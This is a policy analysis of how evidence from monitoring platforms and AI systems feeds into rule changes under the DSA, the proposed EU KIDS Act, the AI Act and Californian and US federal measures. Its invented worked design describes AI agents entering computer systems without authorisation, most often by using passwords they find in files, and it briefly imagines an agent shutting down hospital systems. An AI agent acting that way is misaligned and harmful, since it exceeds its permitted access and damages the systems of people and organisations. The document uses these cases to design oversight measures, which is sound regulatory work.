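| Accuracy figures for automated moderation in each of 24 official EU languages | Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, LinkedIn 22 and X seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave neither |
| User numbers in a machine-readable file | YouTube supplied a link to a PDF |
| Standard language codes | TikTok used country codes for seven languages in one file |
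| Matching counts of actions after notices from "trusted flaggers", expert bodies whose notices get priority | YouTube had 84 in its report and one in the database; X had 922 and none; Pinterest had 362 and none |

Software could catch the first three defects before publication. Differences in how platforms interpret a category would be harder to correct. When platforms find illegal content themselves, most record it only as a breach of their own terms. LinkedIn and Pinterest say they do this even when the content breaks both the law and their terms. Snapchat was the only platform that systematically marked such cases, which made up 28.9% of its actions based on its terms. Lawmakers therefore cannot learn from these reports how much illegal content the platforms found. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, especially of "automated" moderation, and controlled ways to depart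 from the template when a platform cannot supply the required information.

The templates did make these defects easier to find. Because the reports and the database now use the same categories, researchers could compare them with software instead of by hand.

Critics also doubt that such data would reveal much about harm, even if it were accurate. *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, analysed every statement in the database about decisions made on 31 July 2024. Many platforms had chosen the category "scope of platform service", which could cover anything from nudity to an unsupported language. Another category combined illegal speech with speech that was harmful but legal. This evidence is limited to one day before the templates, but the category that platforms used most in 2026 was just as vague.

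The European Commission says that people can now easily compare how many decisions platforms make about scams, cyber violence or the protection of minors. These counts help to show what moderators do. But a platform may remove more scams only because it has become better at detecting them, and the number of removals does not show how many people lost money.

### Risk reports and scheduled reviews

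The largest platforms' risk assessments deal with harm more directly. Each year a platform must examine how its service could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or minors, and must reduce those risks. It later publishes the assessment along with an independent audit. National regulators and the Commission must use this material and other sources, such as researchers' data, for a yearly report on the most prominent risks and the best ways to reduce them.

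The first yearly report appeared in November 2025. It mostly summarised what companies and outside groups had already said in public, according to *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025). Platforms reported risks such as child abuse material, covert foreign influence and unsafe medical products. X acknowledged in its assessment that some users censor themselves because of abuse on the platform. The regulators noted that AI moderation can both reduce and create risks.

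The regulators stressed that the report did not set enforcement priorities. They acknowledged that future editions would need more information from outside the platforms, and expected the DSA's data access rules to supply some of it. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that companies are assessing themselves, but vetted researchers had only just begun to apply for data. The DSA also doesn't require anyone to propose a new rule in response to the yearly report.

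Scott reads the report as partly political. It repeatedly defended the DSA as a protection for free expression when the US government was comparing the law to censorship.

The DSA's scheduled reviews are more clearly tied to lawmaking, because the Commission must, "where appropriate", attach a proposal to amend the law. The first review, due in November 2025, covered only which services count as very large and how the DSA fits with other EU laws, and it did not lead to a proposal to amend the DSA. A full evaluation is due by November 2027 and then every five years. It must cover how well enforcement works and how the DSA affects the EU's internal market, small companies and freedom of expression.

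That list does not include whether the risks to users have fallen. The list is not exhaustive, so the Commission may still examine this, but it is not required to use the yearly risk reports to do so. The DSA thus has regular evidence and a scheduled review, the two parts of what McCray and colleagues call planned adaptation, but does not firmly link them.

### From guidelines to the KIDS Act

The Commission proposed new rules for minors, the EU KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026, 14 months before the full evaluation is due. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes how the draft would make parts of the existing guidance binding.

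| | DSA, Article 28 | Guidelines of July 2025 | Proposed KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Not binding | Binding if adopted |
| Main content | "Appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect minors | More than 60 pages of suggested measures, such as making minors' accounts private by default | Specific design rules and a minimum age for accounts |
| Features that encourage excessive use | Not mentioned | Off by default | Platforms must not use them on minors; examples include autoplay and endless feeds without breaks |
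| Small companies | Exempt | Exempt | No general exemption |

Under the proposal, children could open their own accounts on social media and video platforms from the age of 15. A parent could set up a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14, with at most an hour of use a day. The design rules would protect everyone under 18 and also cover online games, app stores, AI companions and general chatbots. The authorities that supervise AI systems under the AI Act would enforce the rules for chatbots.

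The age limit would apply to platforms with risky features, such as feeds based on profiling or contact with strangers. Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that every major platform has at least one. He also notes that the Commission could add features to the list by delegated act, so it could extend the rule in response to evidence about a new feature without a new law. Messaging services would be exempt, although Dreyer thinks much of the risk from unwanted contact arises there.

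The guidelines are not binding, so they did not change a general rule. They also had little time to have an effect before the Commission began reviewing them. That review was already under way by August 2026 (Brandstätter, 2026, *Platforms set to see EU’s full child-safety rulebook take shape by year-end*).

### The evidence behind the proposal

An 83-page staff analysis accompanied the draft. This analysis, the Commission's public statements and its expert panel's work show how much each kind of evidence contributed.

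| Kind of evidence | Role in the Commission's case |
|---|---|
| Expert panel | The report by the panel's two co-chairs is the direct basis of the proposal |
| Surveys and consultations | An EU opinion poll, a study of children's views on age bans, research on children's experiences online, and consultations with children, parents and teachers |
| Academic studies | The panel discussed them at its first meeting; the staff analysis also notes early evidence from Australia's ban |
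| DSA investigations | The Commission cites its cases against TikTok and Meta as evidence that it protects minors |
| Platforms' risk reports | Absent from the main sources that the Commission lists |

The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* presents its list of main sources as a selection, so risk reports may have had some influence even though the list omits them. However, the Commission did not make them central to its public case. The list also omits the DSA investigations.

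The panel met three times between March and June 2026. According to the European Commission, the first meeting examined the scientific evidence on how social media affects children, and the other two dealt mainly with existing laws and policy options. The staff analysis describes an independent process that drew on more than 60 specialists. In *EU-Kommission spielt Gefahren für Grundrechte herunter*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Meineck (2026) objects that the co-chairs did not seek agreement among those specialists, so the report mainly gives the views of two people. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen attended at least two of the meetings, and Commission staff helped the co-chairs with research. The report's conclusions may still be right, but the number of specialists consulted does not show how many agreed with them.

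The surveys are a weak basis for an age limit. Marsh (2026), in *The EU KIDS Act Shows What's Wrong with Europe's Tech Policymaking*, compares the staff analysis with the poll it cites. When asked which measures would be most effective, 54% of parents and 45% of teenagers chose additional age limits. But 47% of parents and 48% of teenagers chose better application of existing rules by platforms, the most popular answer among teenagers. The analysis also cites a study of age bans without mentioning that 33% of children said a ban would make them feel safer online, while 45% disagreed. Even a complete account of these surveys could not show whether an age limit would reduce harm, because they measure opinions.

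DSA investigations may have contributed more to the design rules than to the age limit. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations broke the DSA, and the proposal restricts many of the same features on every covered platform. This similarity suggests that the TikTok investigation influenced the general rule, but does not prove it. The guidelines had already addressed such features in July 2025, before the finding, but the investigation began in February 2024, so the Commission could have drawn on it for both the guidelines and the proposal. The Commission is proposing these restrictions before it has made a final decision on whether existing law already forbids the features.

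Political pressure better explains the age limit. In May, before the panel had finished, von der Leyen said that Denmark, nine other member states and the European Parliament wanted a minimum age, according to The Brussels Times' *Von der Leyen signals sweeping restrictions to shield children from online harms*. She also said that a "social media delay" should be considered, depending on the panel's findings. The Commission published its draft the day after her annual State of the Union speech, and Marsh thinks this deadline shaped the draft. He found errors in the staff analysis, including deleted text still showing and an unfinished list of health benefits.

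### Objections and the Commission's answers

More than 170 organisations and experts signed a statement asking the Commission to enforce existing laws and require safer design rather than impose blanket age bans, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026). The signatories also wanted mandatory risk assessments for services that children use. They therefore agree with much of what the Commission proposes on design and disagree mainly about the age limit.

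The EU's data protection supervisor took a similar position in an opinion of 12 November. Meineck (2026) reports in *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen* that he supports EU-wide rules for children but wants fewer age checks. Children can get round the checks with tools that hide their location, and a measure that people regularly evade may only look safe. The supervisor asked lawmakers to examine whether safer design and tools for parents would work as well. He also wants the duty to check ages delayed until suitable technology is available across the EU.

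The staff analysis does not make that comparison. Meineck notes that it treats parental control software only as an addition to age checks, never as an alternative, although EU institutions have agreed that an impact assessment should set out alternative solutions. Such software takes parents time to manage and can normalise surveillance of children. But the analysis cannot show that age checks are necessary if it doesn't compare them with the alternatives.

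The Commission maintains that it took an evidence-based approach from the beginning. It also argues that no existing law starts from the needs of children, and that a single age limit would replace differing national rules, an aim its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* emphasises. Marsh finds the argument for a single limit stronger, since several countries are planning their own bans. But he questions whether the Commission needed a new law to prevent differing national rules, because the legal scholar Martin Husovec has argued that such bans would probably conflict with Article 28 of the DSA anyway.

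Von der Leyen's best answer to the demand for more evidence is that the proposal reverses the burden of proof. Platforms would have to show that their services are safe by design, submit compliance plans and have new products independently audited, according to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. The FDA used similar reasoning when it moved surgical mesh to a higher risk class and made manufacturers prove that the mesh was safe. This argument supports the design rules well, because platforms hold the data and can test their own features. It is weaker for the age limit, because a platform that proved its service safe but kept a feature on the risk list would apparently still have to turn away a 14-year-old who wanted an ordinary account.

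The proposal is not yet law. The Parliament and the Council still have to settle their positions and agree on a text. Public feedback closed on 26 November 2026, and the Commission will send both institutions a summary.

If EU lawmakers keep the age limit, they may not learn whether it works until the review that the draft schedules for 2030. Australia had useful evidence much sooner. Its ban started in December 2025, and LaCasse reports that the country's online safety regulator found in August 2026 that teenagers were getting round it with relative ease. EU lawmakers could require a similar early study, as well as a survey, before the limit applies, of how many under-15s use each service. Platforms' own account figures would not be enough, because they would miss every child who had successfully pretended to be older.

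## What could trigger and authorise changes to AI rules

EU lawmakers may have to wait until 2030 to learn whether an age limit for social media works, but the AI Act already requires the Commission to review some of the Act's rules every year. A review can lead to a rule change only if someone has the power to act on its findings, and that power differs greatly between AI rules.

| Rule | Who can change it | How | Time needed |
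|---|---|---|---|
| EU list of high-risk uses, within its eight existing areas | Commission | Delegated act | Drafting, then three to six months for objections |
| EU computing threshold for the most powerful models | Commission | Delegated act | The same |
| EU bans, new high-risk areas and the definition of a serious incident | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Amendment to the Act | About eight months for the 2026 amendment |
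| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, with companies and experts | New version of the code | No set time |
| Definitions in California's SB 53 | State legislature | New law | Usually most of a yearly session |
| White House accord | White House and the companies that signed | Agreement | No set procedure |

### What the Commission can change by itself

A delegated act is the fastest way to change a binding part of the AI Act. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the delegated act, and sends it to the Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block it within three months, extend that period by three more, or withdraw the Commission's power to adopt such acts. The European Union's 2026 amendment left these safeguards in place.

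Under this power, the Commission can add uses of AI to the high-risk list if they fall within one of the eight areas the list already covers, such as education or employment. For example, it could add AI tutors for schoolchildren, but probably not AI companions, which don't clearly fit any of the areas.

The new use must also be at least as risky as those already on the list. When judging this, the Commission must consider the criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, including how widely people use the system and how much harm it has already caused, as shown for example by reports to national authorities. Because these two criteria cover both exposure and harm, they are the Act's clearest link between monitoring and a general rule.

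However, providers must report serious incidents only for systems that are already high-risk, so evidence about an unlisted use has to come from complaints, journalists or researchers. The power also appears to start only on 2 December 2027, because lawmakers postponed the whole part of the Act that contains it. By then, more than three years of its five-year term, which began in August 2024, will have passed. The term renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

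The Commission can already change the threshold for the most powerful models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission must amend the figure when necessary to keep up with advances in the technology.

It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more ordinary models will cross it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can build equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations could be matched two years later with about 2.2 × 10^24, well below the threshold. Incident data could help decide which change is needed. If models below the threshold caused a growing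 share of serious incidents relative to their use, the threshold would probably be too high. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, so it doesn't always need to change the rule.

No delegated act can change the list of banned practices, the duties in Article 55 for the most powerful models, or the duty in Article 73 to report serious incidents. To make companies report near misses, the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

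The Code of Practice is easier to change but binds only the companies that sign it. Under the Act, the AI Office must encourage updates to the code, particularly as technical standards emerge, but there is no deadline for them. Until 2026 the Commission had the power to approve the code and give it general validity across the EU. The amendment removed that power because lawmakers considered it unnecessary for a code with limited legal effect. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can still impose binding common rules on every provider without a new law.

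The amendment also made monitoring data less uniform. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for providers' plans for monitoring their high-risk systems. To give companies more flexibility, lawmakers replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. That may save small companies work. But if providers measure different things, their data will be hard to compare, as the platforms' early transparency reports were, and regulators will find it harder to base a general rule on it.

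### Scheduled reviews and expert alerts

The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out when the Commission must review the Act.

| Deadline | Subject of the review |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| August 2028, then every four years | New high-risk areas, transparency duties and supervision |
| August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
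| August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, with a proposal to amend it where appropriate |
| August 2031 | Enforcement |

The yearly review is frequent enough to be useful for AI. The Commission must send its findings to the Parliament and the Council, but the article does not require it to publish them or to examine incident reports. The AI Office must develop an "objective and participative methodology" for judging which systems belong on the lists. It could use that methodology to require each review to examine reported incidents and exposure.

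The Office already gathers some of this evidence. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Office presented a survey of technological developments, including incidents, to a forum that advises on the Act. Nobody is required to propose a rule in response to the survey.

The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. A simple majority of the panel must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission may then investigate, but the European Commission's *Article 90* page mentions no deadline or duty to reply. An alert concerns a particular model, so even a successful one leads to action on that product. The panel has no formal way to tell the Commission that a rule is out of date and require an answer.

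Under the 2026 amendment, national authorities have a right to a reply from the AI Office. If one of them gives good reasons to suspect a breach by an AI system that the Office supervises, the Office must, within four months, either say that it intends to act or explain why it won't. Lawmakers could give the scientific panel the same right, and extend it to alerts about the rules themselves.

### California's yearly reports

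Under California's SB 53, state agencies review the evidence and recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents, with the details combined and anonymised. The Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update three definitions that determine who has duties under the law. At present, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

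The reports arrive at a good time, as the legislature begins its session. But the department doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, even though state officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet it. If the definition continues to exclude such events, the yearly incident report could list very few incidents even as serious near misses become more common. The emergency office could also count the incidents that developers reported voluntarily and explain why each one fell outside the definition.

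### The White House accord

The US federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presented it as a way to work with the companies instead of regulating them. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

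Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

The accord binds only the developers that signed it, and any of them can leave. The parties could tighten the January standards within days of an incident, which no legislature could do. They could weaken them just as quickly, and neither change requires anyone to look at incident data first. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

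Even so, the standards could matter later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding, and officials would probably start from the standards already in use. The auditors could therefore help now by counting incidents and agent sessions the same way at all six companies, which would give Congress comparable figures if it decided to legislate. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

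### California's companion chatbot law

Some AI rules have already changed after harm. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

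The law followed several deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill three months later, and Garcia campaigned for it. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over their son's death, and the legislature passed the bill the next month.

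These cases came before the decision, and the bill's supporters cited them. But families and their lawyers, not a monitoring system, uncovered the evidence, and the deaths explain the law better than any data on use, so the law doesn't meet the test for crediting monitoring. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users showed signs of possible suicidal planning only after the governor had signed the bill. If a regulator had received that figure a year earlier, lawmakers could have known the size of the problem without waiting for a lawsuit.

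Like the laws that followed drug scandals, SB 243 creates new monitoring. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Operators do not have to report the number of users or conversations, so a rise in referrals could mean more distress, more customers or better detection. The legislature would need to require those figures before it could judge from these reports whether the law works.

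### The EU's ban on sexual images made without consent

Around the start of 2026, users of X had Grok turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images, often in public replies. The EU later banned AI tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent.

The Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act, published on 19 November 2025 (Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*), contained no such ban. The Parliament and the Council added one, and their provisional agreement of 7 May 2026 included it (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission now lists it as the ninth banned practice, together with AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

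The ban passes the first check because the evidence came before the decision. It barely passes the second. The amendment's preamble mentions the "widespread use" of such systems and the spread of "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, but it gives no figures, cites no incident reports and does not name Grok. The ban fails the third check because a public scandal explains the timing better than monitoring does. Nudification apps had existed for years, and the first yearly review of the banned practices fell due in 2025, yet the Commission's November draft did not propose banning the apps.

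The law changed quickly partly because a bill was already in progress. Lawmakers had to finish it before August 2026, when the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied. The 2007 US drug law benefited similarly from a bill that Congress needed to pass. If a scandal breaks when no suitable bill is pending, the law may take much longer to change.

The ban covers tools intended to make such images. It also covers general image tools if people can predictably and repeatedly produce the images with them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must correct misuse that the provider has observed or others have reported. Evidence from use can therefore help determine whether a product is legal, though such evidence did not prompt the ban.

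### Amendments that responded to costs

Most of the 2026 amendment relaxed or delayed the Act. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments since the Act's adoption in June 2024. Besides postponing the high-risk rules, lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine which products count as high-risk. They also softened the duty on AI literacy, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

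In the preamble, the lawmakers cite experience with putting the Act into practice, including late standards, consultations, and data on the burden for smaller companies. This evidence came before the change, and no scandal forced them to act. But the evidence was about the burden of a rule rather than the products it covers, so it does not show that post-deployment monitoring works for AI.

It also shows why early reviews tend to favour loosening a rule unless someone has measured harm before the rule starts. Companies spend money on compliance before a rule applies, so evidence of its costs arrives early. Evidence of its benefits can arrive only after the rule has applied for some time and authorities have counted the harm that remains. In July 2026, nobody could say how much discrimination the high-risk rules would have prevented, because they had never applied. The delay may still have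 been right, since companies could not follow standards that did not exist.

### Four kinds of trigger

A power to change a rule is of little use if nothing makes the authority consider using it. Scheduled reviews, numerical thresholds, severe events and outside requests can each do this, but each has gaps.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | The AI Act's yearly review | Harm that grows quickly between reviews | An agency reviews old papers, or a company delays bad news until after the date |
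| Numerical threshold | 10^25 training operations | Harm that nobody counts, and new kinds of harm | A company detects less, merges several incidents into one or stays just below the line |
| Severe single event | The Grok images | Small harms spread over many people | A company controls when and how it discloses the event |
| Outside petition or alert | An alert from the scientific panel | People with no expert or organisation to speak for them | Competitors or campaigners submit weak evidence, or the authority simply doesn't reply |

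A scheduled review is the hardest trigger to game if the law sets a date and outsiders can enforce it. Lawsuits over missed deadlines kept the US air pollution reviews going. A scheduled review also takes place when nobody has noticed a problem, while the other triggers fail in that case. Its main weakness is speed, because a developer may replace its model several times in the year between two reviews.

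Numerical thresholds trigger action faster and leave officials less room to ignore a problem. For medical devices, for example, Mooghali and colleagues suggested a threshold based on the number of serious recalls. But such thresholds are only as reliable as the counts they use.

A severe event should trigger a change to AI rules, even without statistics, when a single repetition would be intolerable, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's systems. But one event cannot show how common a problem is, and people may remember it for reasons unrelated to its danger.

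People can use petitions to report problems that official counts miss. The EU's brain stimulator rule, which followed a request without any empirical safety study, shows the risk of accepting petitions too easily. A petitioner should have to supply some evidence of harm, and the authority should have to respond publicly.

In 2026, lawmakers rejected another kind of trigger, a European Commission proposal to start the high-risk rules once support such as technical standards became available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates. Companies help to write technical standards, so the Commission's condition could have rewarded them for working slowly. Its draft limited this risk by setting final dates after which the rules would apply anyway, and lawmakers kept those dates but dropped the condition. Companies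 gained certainty, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready sooner.

### A worked design

The triggers work better together. The following invented case shows how a law could combine them for AI agents that enter computer systems without permission.

**1. Data.** Large developers report every quarter how many sessions their agents ran and how often an agent entered a system without authorisation, whether or not it did damage. Repeated entries from the same fault count as one incident. The reports also give the dates of changes to models and detectors, as the minimum data set for usage requires.

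| | Baseline year | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 1.6 billion | 600 million |
| Incidents | 96 | 78 |
| Incidents per 100 million sessions | 6 | 13 |

**2. Threshold.** The regulator must respond when the rate is at least double the baseline, there are at least 20 incidents from two or more developers, and chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Here the rate is 2.17 times the baseline, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 2.9, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

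Better detection might explain the increase, however, so a developer that introduces a new detector must run the old one beside it for a quarter. If the old detector finds 75 of the 78 incidents, the comparable rate is 12.5, still more than double the baseline. If it finds only 60, the rate is 10, which is 1.67 times the baseline and below the threshold.

**3. Public reply.** The developers send their figures by 31 October. By 30 November the regulator publishes the totals and says whether it will act and why. Its investigators report that in 45 of the 78 incidents the agent had used a password it found in a file. In its reply, the regulator therefore proposes a measure to address agents' use of passwords they find, rather than a general limit on agents.

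**4. Interim measure.** From 15 December every large developer must make its agents ask a person before using a password that the user did not supply. The measure lasts six months and the regulator can renew it once. The regulator may use only the kinds of interim measure that the legislature has listed in advance, and the list does not include banning a product outright.

**5. Full rule-making.** The regulator publishes a draft of the permanent rule by 31 March, takes comments, and decides by 30 September. If it misses that date, the interim measure expires in December and companies go back to the old rule.

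**6. Expiry.** The permanent rule lapses after three years unless the regulator publishes an evaluation and renews it.

For comparison, the evaluation can use incidents that the rule does not target. Suppose agents run 700 million sessions in a later quarter.

| Incidents per 100 million sessions | Before the measure | After the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent used a password it found | 7.5 (45 incidents) | 2.0 (14 incidents) |
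| Other causes | 5.5 (33 incidents) | 5.6 (39 incidents) |

Only the incidents that the rule targets have become rarer, so the rule is a more likely explanation than a general improvement in the models. If the rate of other incidents had fallen by the same proportion, the case for renewing the rule would be weaker.

The baseline year has to stay fixed until the regulator finishes a review. A threshold that compared each quarter with the average of the previous four would miss a steady rise. If the rate grew by 20% every quarter, it would more than double in a year but never exceed about 1.5 times that average.

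Developers could also inflate the baseline. Adding 60 trivial incidents to the first year would raise the baseline rate from 6 to 9.75, and the later rate of 13 would then be only a third higher. An auditor would need to check a sample of the incidents reported in the baseline year and also look for unreported ones later.

A rate can also stay constant while total harm grows. If agents ran ten times as many sessions with the same rate of break-ins, ten times as many systems would suffer a break-in. The law should therefore set a second threshold for the total number of incidents. A single severe incident, or a petition that meets a minimum standard of evidence, should start the same 30-day period for a public reply. A yearly review would cover whatever these triggers missed.

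No authority described here could run this process today. The EU would have to amend the AI Act, because the Commission's delegated powers do not extend to safety measures for agents. The Act also lacks a procedure, found in some other EU laws, for urgent delegated acts, which apply immediately and lapse if the Parliament or the Council objects. California's agencies can only recommend that the legislature make changes. US federal agencies can sometimes issue an interim rule without taking comments first, but Congress would have to give one of them authority over AI agents.

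### Objections to frequent revision

Companies need to know what the law will require when a product is ready. The 2026 amendment, which delayed most of the high-risk rules, came into force on 27 July, six days before those rules would have applied. Companies that had prepared on time had already paid for work that their slower competitors could now put off, and next time they may wait too. A law can reduce this problem by limiting ordinary changes to one date a year and giving companies notice. Emergency measures would still arrive suddenly, so they should be narrow and temporary.

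Exempting products already on sale from new rules, as the AI Act does for many high-risk systems, also makes rules more stable. But an exemption without an end date can leave the oldest systems under the weakest rules. For AI, giving existing systems a fixed period to comply is the better compromise.

Rules written after a vivid case may be badly aimed, because the public wants action after reading about a dead child or a humiliated woman, and a legislator who asks for exposure data can look heartless. The chatbot law and the image ban answer this objection reasonably well, since both require specific precautions and leave the underlying technology legal. The image ban's preamble also explains how the rule applies to cartoons, medical images and virtual clothes fitting. A stronger objection is that legislatures have limited time, so a harm without a memorable victim, such as a CV filter that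 rejects older applicants, may never reach the agenda. Thresholds and scheduled reviews help because they don't depend on a memorable case.

Frequent revision also gives industry more chances to influence the rules. Large companies can send experts to every consultation, while most people harmed by an AI system don't know one is happening. Companies also hold most of the data, and under the White House accord they are promising to meet standards for their own controls. Fixing the rules would not prevent this influence, since companies can also lobby to keep an outdated rule. Publishing the evidence behind each proposal would help more, as would requiring the regulator to present data on harm beside data on cost, or to admit that it has none.

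The last common objection is that unelected officials should not make law. EU delegated acts answer much of this objection because they can change only non-essential parts of a law, and elected bodies can block each one. California's approach is more democratic, since elected members vote on every change, but a good recommendation can fail because the legislature is busy. The interim measure in the worked design falls between the two, since officials would act first, but only from a list that legislators had approved and only for a limited time.

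The objection is much stronger against informal power. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the US government reviews frontier models through a voluntary framework. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the AI policy campaign group ARI, asked the president to publish the framework. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the president has in effect created a licensing system, in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. Supporters can reply that the companies take part voluntarily and that the government can adapt quickly to new risks. But outsiders cannot tell whether evidence changes a standard they cannot read. A delegated act at least has a public text, and elected politicians can reject it by a set date.

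### When evidence supports looser rules

A monitoring system that can only tighten rules would be biased, and companies would have good reason to withhold data from it. Looser rules can also benefit the public. A school may give up a useful tutoring tool because the paperwork costs too much, and no incident database records what the pupils lose. Most of the FDA's recent reclassifications moved devices to a lower class, so loosening rules is a normal part of regulating medical devices, an older field than AI.

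The AI Act allows the Commission to remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses significant risks and if removing it does not reduce the overall level of protection. Taken literally, the second condition is hard to meet, because almost any safeguard gives some protection. The Commission can also add exceptions for systems within listed uses when it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that they pose no significant risk.

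The 2026 amendment goes further for AI in certain products, such as medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts specifying where it can limit the AI Act's requirements because other EU safety laws protect people at least as well. This avoids duplicate work and may be sensible, but the Act sets no similar deadline for adding a dangerous use to the list.

A rule may be the reason incidents are rare, so low incident numbers alone do not justify removing it. A regulator could test whether a requirement is still needed by relaxing it for a limited group. For example, it could let some agents use passwords they find, without approval, on test systems that contain no real data, then compare their incident rate with that of other agents. If the rates stayed similar for a year, the regulator could extend the exemption to low-risk work. If incidents rose, the old requirement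 would return automatically. Companies asking for the exemption would have to supply the usage data, so they would have a reason to measure harm carefully.
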